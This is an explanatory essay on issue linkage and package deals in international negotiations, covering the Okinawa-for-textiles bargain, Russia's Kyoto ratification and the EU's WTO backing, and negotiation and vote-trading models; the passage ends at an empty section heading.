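# Issue linkage and package deals in international negotiations

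## What it means to link issues in a negotiation

Issue linkage means making agreement or compliance on one issue depend on another issue. Governments do it in trade rounds, arms control, alliances and environmental treaties, mostly when a deal on one issue alone would leave a party worse off and a gain on another can make up for the loss. The result is often a package deal, in which the parties accept or reject several issues together as one proposal. Economists and political scientists have written about linkage since the late 1970s, largely in its favour, but governments keep issues in separate agreements far more often than they join them. The economist Giovanni Maggi pointed out this mismatch in a 2016 survey, and Vaaßen (2022) returned to it in *The scope of international agreements*.

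### Okinawa for textiles

American forces seized the Japanese island of Okinawa in the Second World War, and the United States still governed it in the late 1960s. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato had publicly promised to get it back. President Richard Nixon had promised fewer Japanese imports to the textile mills of the American South, which had helped him win the 1968 election. Sato could not simply give way on textiles, because textile exporters were a large part of his coalition. According to *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010), Nixon decided to link the two issues around May 1969, after his advisers concluded that pressing Tokyo on either one alone would fail.

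Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger settled the terms through a private channel with Sato's emissary, Kei Wakaizumi. On 30 September 1969 Kissinger gave Wakaizumi two sets of minimum conditions at once, one for using Okinawa's bases in nuclear operations after the handover and the other for textile imports. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Briefing Paper Prepared for President Nixon*, which Nixon received before he met Sato that November, contains the textile conditions. For at least five years, Japan would hold its exports of wool and man-made-fibre textiles to the level of a recent twelve months, plus growth roughly equal to that of the American market. Neither government would publicly link any of this with Okinawa.

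Sato then failed to deliver the settlement he had promised for the end of 1969. In March 1970 he was still telling a diplomat in Washington to find "a way of sneaking off behind the scenes" to see Kissinger, according to The Japan Times' *Sato eyed secret talks to resolve U.S. textiles row* (2011). In August 1971 Nixon put a 10 percent surcharge on imports. A month later he told the Japanese foreign minister that he could wait for a textile agreement until 15 October at the latest. When the minister asked what would happen then, Nixon replied that he could not say, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He had already decided to impose limits under emergency powers. Japan signed on 15 October, the Senate approved the Okinawa treaty on 10 November, and Japan regained the island in May 1972.

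Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong sold textiles to the same American market, and Taiwan and South Korea also relied on American protection. Treasury Secretary John Connally wanted to use linkage again. In the Office of the Historian's *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of the Treasury Connally*, from April 1971, he urges Nixon to look for things these places already had that Washington could take away. Nixon answers that he is for military and economic linkage "if it serves our overall interests". But Musgrave shows from the tape that Nixon ruled it out for Taiwan in the same meeting. The package there had to stay economic because anything more would interfere with "another, much bigger game", the secret opening to Communist China, which Connally knew nothing about.

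In June the textile envoy, David Kennedy, tried from Taipei to link a textile deal to the Senkaku Islands, which Taiwan claimed and Washington was about to pass to Japan along with Okinawa. He believed that he could get a deal only if Washington held the islands back. Nixon regretted that he could not help because the United States had made too many commitments to back off, according to the reply reprinted in Yabuki and Selden's *The Origins of the Senkaku/Diaoyu Dispute between China, Taiwan and Japan* (2014).

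Musgrave concludes that a president controls which links reach the negotiating table and uses that control for his own ends. Nixon forced the link on Japan because it helped him politically, and blocked it for Taiwan because it would have meant giving up something he wanted more. This explanation fits Taiwan well but South Korea and Hong Kong less well, since neither stood in the way of the China opening to the same degree. It also overstates how completely Nixon refused linkage. In *Letter From President Nixon to Korean President Park*, he offered Seoul extra economic aid to cushion the effect of textile limits, and the message that turned down Kennedy's island plan came with a promise to review Taiwan's defence needs "in a favorable and forthcoming way". He was willing to add sweeteners, but not to threaten Taiwan's security or reopen the Okinawa deal.

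### The basic terms

An issue here is any matter that negotiators could settle by itself. Each state judges an offer against its no-agreement outcome, which is what it gets if the talks fail. On textiles alone, Sato's no-agreement outcome was fairly good because Japanese mills would keep exporting, with some risk that Congress would later pass quotas. The zone of agreement is the set of deals that every party whose consent is needed prefers to no agreement. For textiles alone, that zone was empty or nearly so. Adding Okinawa gave Sato something he valued more than the mills' lost sales, on terms Nixon could accept.

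A party can also obtain another's consent with a side payment, which is money or another transfer, such as the aid offered to Seoul. A side payment differs from a linked concession only in what changes hands, but this can matter a good deal in domestic politics, where a prime minister who regains a lost province is in a better position than one who accepts money.

### What a link is for

Maggi's survey sorts linkage by its purpose. Vaaßen gives a compact summary.

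Negotiation linkage is bargaining over several issues together to reach a deal, as Nixon and Sato did in 1969. Enforcement linkage applies after a deal is made and punishes a breach on one issue with a penalty on another, as when two states agree that whichever breaks their pollution treaty will lose its tariff cuts. Participation linkage penalises states that stay out of an agreement, or reserves a benefit for those that join. The best-known proposal of this kind is the economist William Nordhaus's "climate club", whose members would cut emissions and charge import duties on goods from countries outside it.

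One treaty can contain all three kinds of linkage, but they solve different problems, so an argument for one is not an argument for the others. Negotiation linkage helps when states value the issues differently. Maggi found that if two issues are alike in every relevant way and do not affect each other, none of the three kinds gains anything. If the issues do affect each other, enforcement linkage may help. If states' positions on the issues differ, any of the three can make everyone better off, though Maggi adds that some states may still end up worse off from the link.

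Participation linkage depends heavily on what other states do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that tying trade to a goal such as climate protection produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each state's best move is to do what the others are doing. A state would want to join a large club but not a small one.

### Exchange and threat

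Linkage by exchange means offering a concession on one issue in return for a concession on another. The other side can refuse and be no worse off than before the offer. Linkage by threat worsens the no-agreement outcome, so a side that refuses loses something it now has. Tollison and Willett (1979) argued for linkage by exchange in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, but observed that most of the prominent proposals of the day looked more like attempts to carry power from one field into another.

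Connally's idea was purely a threat, while the Okinawa bargain changed over time. In 1969 it was mostly an exchange, though between very unequal partners. By the autumn of 1971 Nixon had a surcharge and a deadline with an unspoken penalty in place, and Japan faced losses that had not been part of the original trade. Nixon seems to have thought that Okinawa no longer gave him leverage. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records his complaint a week before the deadline: "All we got was a promise. Never again." Musgrave disagrees, arguing that the White House never separated the two issues and kept reminding Sato that Southern senators could still block the treaty. Both can be right, since the Senate had yet to vote, but this means nobody can say how much of the final agreement came from the link and how much from the threat of quotas.

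To make a threat, a state also needs something it can withhold. The United States had trade grievances against Canada in the same years but made almost no progress on them. Kissinger's explanation, which Musgrave adopts, was that Washington could not dissociate itself from Canada's defence and would have had to protect Canada whatever Ottawa did about cars.

### Tactical and substantive links

The political scientist Ernst Haas drew a different distinction in *Why Collaborate?* (1980), between tactical and substantive links. A link is tactical when negotiators join unrelated issues to gain leverage, and substantive when the issues affect each other and the parties understand how. The link between textiles and Okinawa was tactical, because the textile trade had no effect on the bases. A link between trade and cross-border pollution is closer to substantive, because a tariff cut can move factories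 and their pollution from one country to another.

Whether the linked issues affect each other matters most after the deal is signed. Once Japan had Okinawa back, it had no reason connected to the island to keep limiting its textile exports. When the issues do affect each other, a state that backs out of one half of the deal damages its own interest in the other, so the link doesn't depend only on bargaining power.

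Haas also argued that the boundary moves, because states redefine what counts as one issue as their knowledge changes. The boundary is therefore open to dispute in any given case. He called the package in the law of the sea talks "premature" because ocean resources had little in common except being on or under the water. A blog post, *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), quotes this verdict and flatly rejects it. Haas probably went too far. Wider territorial seas put more straits inside some state's waters, so a navy cannot judge a rule on territorial seas without knowing the rule on straits. But other pairs of ocean issues, such as fishing and deep-sea mining, had much less to do with each other.

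### Linkage and tie-in

In all the cases above, the states could also have settled the issues separately, but some negotiations don't allow this. Conconi and Perroni (2001), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-In in Multilateral Negotiations*, use "linkage" only for the option of agreeing across several issues, and "tie-in" for a rule that agreements must cover several issues. The single undertaking of the trade rounds, under which all members accept all results together, is a tie-in.

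Conconi and Perroni show that a tie-in can have the opposite effect to linkage instead of reinforcing it. In their model, countries may sign separate agreements on trade and pollution with different partners. A global deal on both issues is stable if no group of countries can gain by breaking away, counting only groups that would themselves hold together. A tie-in rules out some breakaways because no country can keep the trade agreement and skip the pollution agreement. This helps when countries are tempted to skip the pollution agreement, as they are when pollution cuts matter little compared with trade and outsiders enjoy cleaner air without making the cuts themselves.

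The rule also limits how the other countries can respond if one considers leaving altogether. Without the tie-in, they might regroup issue by issue in a way that makes leaving unattractive. With it, they can respond only with agreements that cover every issue. Where pollution cuts are expensive and there is little to gain from other countries' partial efforts, a single country may then find it both attractive and feasible to stay outside, and a global deal that would have held without the rule collapses. Conconi and Perroni show this with worked examples of three countries. The examples prove that both outcomes are possible, but they don't show how often real negotiations resemble either.

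### Whose consent a package needs

Negotiators agree first, and then in most countries a legislature has to approve what they signed. The Okinawa treaty passed the Senate by 84 votes to 6, as the Nixon Foundation (2015) recounts, but the upper house of Japan's parliament approved it by only 131 to 108. International organisations can add a further hurdle. Under a consensus rule a decision passes only if no member present formally objects, so one unhappy member can stop a package that everybody else wants. (A member need not like the package. It only has to keep quiet.)

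Musgrave uses a small model to show how linkage can help. A president proposes a policy, and if either a legislature or a foreign government vetoes it, current policy stays. On each of two issues, the foreign government's ideal policy is at 0, the legislature's at 1 and the president's at ½. Current policy is at ¾ on the first issue and ¼ on the second. The legislature will veto any reduction on the first, and the foreign government any increase on the second, so the president cannot move either issue to ½ by proposing it separately. If the president proposes ½ on both at once, the legislature and the foreign government each end up about 0.71 from their ideal points instead of 0.79. Both accept, and the president gets the policy he wanted on both issues.

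The result depends on Musgrave's use of straight-line distance to add up each player's losses. This measure counts one large disappointment as worse than two middling ones. If the players summed their losses issue by issue, the total would be 1 both before and after the deal, and neither would have a reason to agree. No one in the model ends up worse off than under current policy, so it describes exchange under a powerful chairman better than it describes the threats of 1971. It also assumes that everyone knows what everyone else will accept, but Nixon, Kissinger and even Sato misjudged what Japanese politics would allow.

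Secrecy probably made that worse. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the documents on Japan notes that the hidden link left officials and the public on both sides unpersuaded. Kissinger complained that he had to win bureaucrats over to policies that "must seem pretty ridiculous to them", because they did not know about the bargain behind the policies. A package has to make sense to people who did not help negotiate it.

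### What a designer has to settle

Anyone building a package should first ask whether linking the issues makes room for agreement, then how it would harm states outside the deal. Kennedy recommended his island plan partly because it would come at Japan's expense. The next choice is how tightly to tie the issues. These choices are especially hard in arms control and alliances, where a state can lose its security through a bad trade. If the package is meant to stop a state from doing something dangerous, the designer has to ask whether shared benefits are enough to secure that restraint. The designer also has to ask what would make each side keep its half once the other has delivered, which was the problem Nixon complained about. Packages also stall, sometimes because a state withholds consent from a measure it could accept on its own in order to extract a concession on something else. Somebody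 then has to recognise this and find a way to separate the issues. Proposals to tie AI safety commitments to shared benefits, chips or trade face all of these questions, starting with what such a package could contain and whether states would agree to it and stay in it.

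## Working out whether a link opens room for agreement

A negotiator can test a proposed link by scoring each issue for each state, with no agreement counted as zero, and then adding up each state's scores. Suppose issue X is worth +6 to state A and −2 to state B, while issue Y is worth −3 to A and +5 to B. B will refuse X on its own, and A will refuse Y. If they must take both issues or neither, A gets 6 − 3 = +3 and B gets −2 + 5 = +3, so both should sign.

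Tollison and Willett based their case for linkage on the economic theory of exchange, in which two people trade because each values what the other has more than what they give up. In linkage, states trade concessions. Neither state has to be generous or weak to make the trade, and states that link issues this way can complete more mutually beneficial agreements than states that negotiate every issue separately.

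X fails on its own even though A and B together would gain 4 from it, because B's government answers for B's loss and gets no credit for A's gain. Willett (1980) made this point to his fellow economists in *Some Aspects of the Public-Choice Approach to International Economic Relations*, arguing that governments often pass up the policy with the largest total gain because they care who gets it. He also warned against treating a nation as a single rational actor, which is what adding up one payoff per country does. A's +3 might be +6 for its exporters and −3 for its farmers, and the farmers will fight the package as hard as they would have fought Y.

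A's and B's scores don't need a common unit, because each party weighs its own gain only against its own loss.

### Adding and subtracting issues

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated both the issues and the parties as things negotiators choose. Adding or removing an issue can create, enlarge, shrink or destroy a zone of agreement, and can shift the gains towards one side. Three more issues illustrate most of these effects. Z is worth −4 to A and +1 to B, P is worth +1 to each, and Q is worth +2 to A and −3 to B.

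| Proposal | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | +6 | −2 | B refuses |
| Y alone | −3 | +5 | A refuses |
| X and Y | +3 | +3 | Both accept |
| X, Y and Z | −1 | +4 | A refuses |
| P alone | +1 | +1 | Both accept |
| P and Q | +3 | −2 | B refuses |

B's delegation has reason to try adding Z, since B would do better with it. But Z would leave A worse off than no deal, so the zone of agreement disappears until someone removes Z. If Z reduced A's gain by only 2, A would still end at +1 and sign. B would then get Z without giving anything in return, provided A believed that B would otherwise walk away from a deal worth 3 to B. Sebenius had this sort of one-sided gain from power in mind.

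A and B can agree on P without linking it to any other issue. If A insists on tying it to Q to get +3, A ends up with 0, because B would rather lose P than accept both. A can easily make this mistake because its own payoff is higher with Q included, and it may know very little about B's.

Sebenius cautioned that complexity, the costs of bargaining and unforeseen connections between issues could upset the analysis. The number of combinations alone is a difficulty. Two issues allow four, counting the empty one, but ten issues allow 1,024, and each delegation would have to know its own score for any combination that somebody might propose. (The table also omits states that aren't at the talks, some of which may pay for the deal.)

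### When money could do the same job

Suppose the scores are in money and the two governments can pay each other. A could buy B's consent to X for 4, leaving each of them 2 better off, and B could buy A's consent to Y for 4, leaving each of them 1 better off. Both issues would then pass separately. The payments cancel, so each state ends up with +3, the same result the package achieves without any payments. Any price between 2 and 6 for X, and between 3 and 5 for Y, would also leave both governments better off.

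Conconi (2001), in *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*, points out that money is a better tool than issue linkage where governments can use it. A state with cash does not have to find a suitable second issue. But she adds that states seldom settle disputes with money, and Just and Netanyahu (2000), in *The importance of structure in linking games*, likewise expect states to compensate each other in kind.

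Governments rarely pay each other cash for concessions because the payments are hard to defend politically. A legislature usually has to approve the money in public, and the opposition will call it tribute to a foreign government. The government that takes the money looks as if it has sold a principle, and other states may learn to object until they are paid too. The exceptions tend to be embarrassing. The United States once agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year so that it could keep subsidising American cotton farmers, and trade experts criticised the deal harshly. A concession on another issue is easier to defend at home, as the return of Okinawa was for Sato. Linkage therefore matters most where a payment is impractical or politically unacceptable. Where a payment is practical and acceptable, a designer should probably consider it before looking for a second issue.

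### What a useful link needs

When two states have opposed interests on both issues, linking them opens room for agreement only if the states rank the issues differently, so that each gives up something it cares about less than the other does. In the working example, B gives up 2 on X and gets 5 on Y, while A gives up 3 on Y and gets 6 on X. If X were instead worth +4 to A and −4 to B, and Y the reverse, the package would be worth zero to both, and neither would have a reason to sign it.

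Each side's gains also have to cover its losses. If A lost 7 on Y instead of 3, the package would leave A at −1. Halving Y might still make the package acceptable to both, since A would lose 3.5 and B would gain 2.5, for totals of +2.5 for A and +0.5 for B. Negotiators can scale a tariff cut or a quota in this way, but not the ratification of a treaty.

Just and Netanyahu combine the two requirements, arguing that a link works when the two issues favor opposite sides by similar amounts. Their motivating case is water in Israel and the Palestinian territories, where joint projects seemed likely to benefit Israel far more and so seemed unfair to the Palestinian side, however large the total gain. They model two issues as two games in which each state either cooperates or defects. If the states play the games separately, neither will accept an outcome that makes it worse off on that issue. Linking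 the games lets a state accept a loss on one issue if it gains enough on the other, which makes more outcomes possible.

Linking two issues often adds surprisingly little. If full cooperation would already benefit both states on both issues, and the games representing those issues are reasonably alike, linking them does not improve on full cooperation. It only extends the range of lopsided outcomes, which the states would choose mainly if they cared about how evenly they shared the gains. Earlier advocates of linked games had mostly picked examples in which linking was clearly better, but Just and Netanyahu found a wide variety of cases in which it was not.

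The arithmetic so far assumes that X is worth the same to A whether or not Y goes ahead. Suppose that X opens B's market to A's factories, and Y obliges A to close the dirtiest of those factories. A then has less to sell, so X might be worth 2 to it instead of 6. The package gives A 2 − 3 = −1 and fails, although the separate scores add up to +3. Two issues can also raise each other's value, so that a package that fails on the separate scores is worth accepting.

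Scoring each issue separately can mean little when the issues affect each other. Conconi gives the example of tariffs and other barriers to imports. A government that agrees to cut its tariffs but remains free to set quotas or product rules has a reason to use those instead, and if they protect its industries equally well, the tariff agreement achieves nothing. Negotiators have to take such issues together whether or not they want a trade-off between them, and they should score the whole combination, as navies had to do with territorial seas and straits.

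### When each side hides what it wants

Only B really knows that it loses 2 from X, and it has good reason to exaggerate, because a larger claimed loss will bring it a larger concession. A can do the same with Y. If B claims to lose 6 from X and A claims to lose 7 from Y, each appears to lose 1 from the package overall, and their bluffing may prevent a deal that would actually give each of them a gain of 3.

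Linking issues can make bluffing less attractive. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) proved this for a large class of decisions in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. In the simplest example, from an extended draft they circulated in 2004, two parties choose between two options. Each party is equally likely to favour either option, and equally likely to care a lot (a stake of 2) or a little (a stake of 1). When they disagree, the sensible rule is to side with whichever cares more. This rule fails for a single decision because both will always say they care a lot. They can do no better than vote and toss a coin to break a tie.

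If the parties face two such decisions, a linked rule can let each call only one important. Suppose they disagree on both, and the first party cares more about the first decision while the second party cares more about the second. If they tossed a coin for each decision, there would be a one-in-four chance that each party lost the decision it cared about more and won the other. Under the linked rule, each wins the one it cares about more. Lying would hurt a party, because using its one claim on the lesser decision leaves it none for the greater. The rule can still lead to mistakes, since a party that cares equally about both decisions has to mislabel one. But when the parties disagree on a decision and one cares more about it, the chance of deciding against that party falls from a half to a quarter.

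More decisions bring further gains. A party that faces a long run of decisions like these will care strongly about roughly half of them, so if it may call exactly half important, it will seldom have to mislabel any. Jackson and Sonnenschein estimate that the share of decisions on which the limit forces a false answer shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions would cut the share to about a tenth. This bound is cautious, and the gains can come much faster. In another of their examples, two parties divide objects without payments, and each object is equally likely to be worth 1 or 10 to each party. Tossing a coin for a single object gives an average combined value of 5.50. Linking two objects raises the average to 7.19 per object, and linking four raises it to 7.50. The maximum possible is 7.75.

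Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, corrected the published definition of near-truthfulness by loosening one bound, and the main theorem still holds. For bargaining between a buyer and a seller, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined procedure that approaches full efficiency exponentially fast.

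The procedure depends on a party accepting or rejecting the whole set, because withdrawing single items would allow what Jackson and Sonnenschein call "skimming". They imagine a seller with ten items, five that she values at 8 and five that she values at 0. The rules require her to declare a high value on five and a low value on five. If she may withdraw single items afterwards, she can declare a high value on the five she values at 0, sell those at an average price of 4.5 instead of the 3 she would get by reporting honestly, and then withdraw the five she values at 8.

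Probably not much of the theorem carries over to treaties, though perhaps some of the intuition does. The proof concerns many copies of the same kind of decision, where each party's preferences on one are independent of its preferences on the next. It also requires someone to set the limit who knows roughly how often each party cares strongly. A tariff negotiation over hundreds of similar products comes fairly close to these conditions, but a package of three or four unlike issues does not. Jackson and Sonnenschein say that little is known in general about linking a small number of dissimilar problems.

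With so few issues, a state might honestly regard all of them as vital, and a limit on how many it can call vital would penalize it for telling the truth. A state may also care strongly about every issue at the same time, for instance when its government faces an election and cannot risk losing on any of them. If a party always cares equally about every issue, the gain from linking disappears, because it has no less important issue to concede in return for a more important one.

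A chair can still borrow an idea from Jackson and Sonnenschein, who describe a variant in which the parties rank the decisions and ties go to whichever party ranked that decision higher. The chair then needs to know much less about how strongly the parties tend to feel. Asking delegations to rank their demands will not guarantee honesty over four issues, but it makes bluffing harder than letting them call every demand a top priority.

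### Russia, Kyoto and the WTO

In 2004 the European Union wanted Russia to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Russia wanted the EU's support for joining the World Trade Organization (WTO). Kyoto could take effect only when the industrialised countries that had ratified it accounted for 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, only Russia's share, 17.4 percent, was large enough to bring the treaty into force, according to *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom 2007). The EU had been insisting that Russia raise its low domestic energy prices to world levels before joining the WTO.

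A month before the trade, the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2004) publicly described Kyoto as the "big, valuable card" with which Russia could persuade the EU to give way. On 21 May 2004, at a summit in Moscow, the EU dropped its demand on energy prices and signed an agreement backing Russia's WTO entry. According to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004), Russia pledged "in return" to move ahead with Kyoto. Russia ratified the protocol on 5 November, and it came into force in February 2005.

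The exchange looks like the pair X and Y. The EU gained a great deal from ratification and gave up a demand on energy prices that it could do without. Russia gained better terms for WTO entry and accepted limits on its emissions. But the comparison holds only if Kyoto alone would have left Russia worse off, which is doubtful. The protocol capped Russia's emissions at their 1990 level, and by 2000 the collapse of Soviet industry had cut them by about 30 percent. The Carnegie Endowment article concluded that ratification would cost Russia nothing.

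President Vladimir Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, disagreed. He expected Russia's economy to double in a decade and push emissions past the limit, and he calculated that staying under it would hold growth to 1.25 percent a year. Most economists rejected this. A team at the American group Environmental Defense estimated that even if the economy doubled by 2012, Russia would reach only 86 percent of its allowance, as Henry and Sundstrom report. If the critics were right, Russia's score on Kyoto was around zero or slightly positive. In that case, the link let Russia collect a concession for something it could have done anyway at little or no loss, rather than opening a zone of agreement that had been missing. This looks more like Sebenius's one-sided gain than Tollison and Willett's exchange.

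The Kyoto Protocol also offered Russia cash, since it could sell its unused emission allowances. In 2001, estimates of the possible income ranged from $4 billion to $35 billion a year. After the United States withdrew, a 2004 estimate put it between $150 million and $2 billion. That was small compared with Russia's income from oil. A former head of its environment agency said that money of this kind was "of no interest to the authorities", but they were interested in the terms for WTO entry.

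Neither side ever formally acknowledged that Russia had backed Kyoto in return for a WTO deal with the EU. Putin denied that there had been a formal bargain, but he said at the summit that the EU's flexibility "could not but have helped" Moscow's attitude to Kyoto, according to Business Recorder's *Russia gets EU deal on WTO, backs Kyoto* (2004). He also declined to guarantee ratification. His envoy to the EU, Sergei Yastrzhembsky, had been blunter that month, saying that Russia wanted to see its interests satisfied in other spheres and naming the WTO as an example.

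Henry and Sundstrom also interviewed Alexander Golub, an economist at Environmental Defense, who said his organisation had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU withdrew its demand on gas prices. This is the most specific evidence of an exchange, but it comes from one participant speaking a year later, and his organisation had some reason to claim credit. Press accounts add little. The environmental group Bellona quoted an unnamed senior Western source who saw clear signs of "horse-trading" in the trade deal. After the ratification, Bellona reported that Putin had agreed in May to secure it in exchange for EU support, but Putin had said less than that in public.

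All this is strong evidence that Russia treated the two issues as connected and that the EU knew it, but much weaker evidence that the concession on energy prices caused the ratification. Henry and Sundstrom think the concession and Putin's wish to look like a reliable partner to Europe together decided the matter. The economy minister, German Gref, said shortly before ratification that the Kremlin saw ratifying mainly as a gesture to improve the country's image. Henry and Sundstrom reply that a government moved only by its image would have ratified much sooner, and they read the delay as Putin holding out for rewards elsewhere while he checked whether Illarionov's warnings were true.

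That reading fits the timing well, and it fits what Russia got, which was the EU's backing for WTO membership and not membership itself. Russia still had to satisfy the other members and did not join the WTO until August 2012, almost eight years after it ratified Kyoto. Nobody outside the Kremlin can say whether Putin would have ratified without the EU's concession. His prime minister had already announced in September 2002 that Russia would ratify, which is some reason to think he might have.

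## Checking what a trade costs the states outside it

The arithmetic so far has covered only the states making the trade. A package that benefits both of them can still do more harm than good by harming other states. When many states make such packages, even the traders can end up worse off than if nobody had traded. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed how this happens in legislatures when members trade votes, a practice known as logrolling.

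### The vote-trading paradox

Suppose states A, B and C vote by simple majority on six proposals. A1 and A2 favour A, B1 and B2 favour B, and C1 and C2 favour C. Every proposal is worth +3 to the state it favours and −2 to each of the other two. If each state votes in its own interest, all six proposals fail by two votes to one, and each state's payoff is zero.

A and B can do better by trading votes. If A votes for B1 and B votes for A1, both proposals pass, and A and B each gain 3 − 2 = 1. C loses 2 on each proposal, or 4 in all. But B and C can make the same kind of trade with B2 and C1, and so can A and C with A2 and C2.

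| Trades made so far | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A with B | +1 | +1 | −4 |
| B with C as well | −3 | +2 | −3 |
| A with C as well | −2 | −2 | −2 |

By the end all six proposals have passed. Each state has gained 3 twice and lost 2 four times.

Each pair trades anyway because a trade adds 1 to both traders' scores whatever the others have done. Before the last trade, A and C are both at −3, and trading raises them to −2. A can't protect itself by refusing to trade, since B and C can still trade with each other and lower A's score. All three states could promise not to trade, but any two would then gain by breaking the promise. Riker and Brams regarded this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly but all do worse than if everyone had held back.

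Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, recount an example from Riker and Brams in which vote trading leaves every member worse off. All six motions would pass without trading and leave each member at +2, but after three trades all six fail and everyone is at 0. Riker and Brams thought that occasional trading was probably good for society and that the harm came from systematic trading. Their numbers don't support this very well. In the first trade, the two traders gain 2 each and the third member loses 6, so it is already a net loss if the scores can be added together.

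Trading can also stop early, with a worse result for whoever is left out. If A and B trade with each other twice and then stop, they each have +2 and C has −8. C has nothing to offer them, because they already have the votes for everything they want. Casella and Macé describe a similar ending to the original example. They also report that if groups of any size can trade, there is always some sequence of trades that reaches a stable outcome, and no alternative to that outcome would make everyone better off. The outcome that leaves C with −8 meets this description, so the result does little to protect outsiders.

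A chair can do similar damage without any trading between the states. Casella and Macé give an example from the economists Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia. Each state has one proposal, with the same scores of +3 for that state and −2 for each of the others. The chair cuts each proposal in half and pairs the halves into three bills, one for A and B, one for A and C, and one for B and C. Each bill gives the two states it favours 1.5 − 1 = +0.5, so it passes. Once all three bills have passed, all three proposals have been adopted in full and every state is at −1.

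### What a consensus rule changes

Under a consensus rule, C can block A1 and B1, so the trade between A and B achieves nothing. All six proposals fail, and no state falls below zero. But a veto can also block proposals that would do good. Suppose the scores are reversed, so that each proposal makes one state lose 3 and each of the others gain 2. A majority would pass all six and leave every state at +2. Under consensus all six fail, because the state that loses from each proposal objects to it.

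Trading in pairs doesn't solve this. If A accepts a proposal that hurts it and B does the same in return, each gets −3 + 2 = −1, while C gains 4 without giving anything up. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in an article also called *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found this reversal under unanimity. When only some members make trades that would benefit everyone if all made them, the non-trader benefits and the traders don't. The three states have to accept all six proposals together.

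| Scores for each proposal | Majority, no trading | Majority, every pair trades | Consensus, proposals taken singly | Consensus, all six together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 for one, −2 for the others | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 (rejected) |
| −3 for one, +2 for the others | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

Neither rule is better in general. Majority rule lets a coalition shift the burden of its deal onto outsiders. Under consensus, one state that would lose can block a deal that benefits everyone else, and a state that would lose nothing can still use its veto to bargain. Consensus also protects C only if C can risk objecting, which it may not be able to do if it depends on A for its security or export markets.

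### When trading helps

Now suppose each proposal is worth +5 instead of +3 to the state it favours, and still −2 to each of the others. Without trading, all six proposals still fail by two votes to one. If every pair trades, each state gets 10 − 8 = +2, so every state is better off.

A simple vote gives equal weight to a state that hardly minds a proposal and one that badly needs it, and trading can correct for this. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, the economists who did most to defend logrolling, argued in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), that it changes results only when the minority feels more strongly than the majority. But that is also true of harmful trades, such as those where each proposal gives one state a gain of 3 and each of the others a loss of 2, so the size of the difference matters. With three states and the same loss of 2, a pair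 will trade if the favoured state gains more than 2, but trading by every pair benefits everyone only if it gains more than 4, the combined loss to the other two. The paradox occurs when the gain is between 2 and 4. In a larger body of similar members, a bare majority can benefit once the gain exceeds half of the others' combined loss, but everyone benefits only when it exceeds the full loss.

Refusing to link issues can also be harmful. Kadane (1972), in *On Division of the Question*, imagines a committee of three voters considering three proposals, each of which takes a dollar from one voter and gives thirty cents to each of the others. Voted on separately, every proposal passes two to one and everyone ends up forty cents poorer, so Kadane suggests that the committee might do best to adjourn.

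### Packages that defeat each other in a circle

Majority support for a package over settling the issues separately is a weaker argument for the package than it sounds, because most states may also prefer some other package to that one. In the example with scores of +3 and −2, A and B can start with no proposals adopted and outvote C to pass both A1 and B1. A and C can then vote to drop B1, and B and C can then vote to drop A1, which again leaves no proposals adopted.

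| Package | A | B | C | A majority prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proposals | 0 | 0 | 0 | A1 and B1 (A and B) |
| A1 and B1 | +1 | +1 | −4 | A1 alone (A and C) |
| A1 alone | +3 | −2 | −2 | No proposals (B and C) |

Kadane proved a general version of this, and Miller (1975) gives a short proof in *Logrolling and the Arrow Paradox*. The issue-by-issue outcome decides every issue the way most voters want. Any other package decides at least one issue against the majority, so a majority will prefer the same package with that issue reversed. Every package except the issue-by-issue outcome can therefore lose to another. If some package can also defeat the issue-by-issue outcome, then every package can be defeated, and majority votes among them can cycle. The package finally chosen then depends on who sets the agenda and when the voting ends.

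The proof assumes that a voter's preference on one issue doesn't depend on how the others turn out. That assumption fails for issues such as territorial seas and straits. Miller also assumes an odd number of voters, simple majority voting and no ties in anyone's preferences. Kadane assumes that people vote according to their preferences without anticipating how others will vote, an assumption he thinks suits large electorates better than small committees. Under consensus the circle can't start, because leaving the status quo requires everyone's agreement.

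Schwartz (1977), in *Collective Choice, Separation of Issues and Vote Trading*, corrected some writers' claim that vote trading always implies a cycle. If there is an outcome that no winning coalition wants to replace, voting without trades will choose it, but trading can still produce a different one. In a large body, for example, two members with deciding votes can overturn a result that most of the others would rather keep, even when there is no cycle.

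Packages can also unite their opponents. Kadane looked at nine American states that put constitutional revisions to voters between 1967 and 1969. Voters defeated all five revisions that came as a single package. The other four states split theirs into 37 parts, and voters passed 35 of them. Kadane argues that most voters favoured reform, but each provision had a few opponents who disliked it enough to reject the whole package, and in a single package their votes added up. Nine cases can't rule out other explanations, such as the single-package states proposing more ambitious revisions, but the results are consistent with Kadane's.

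### Adding up the losses

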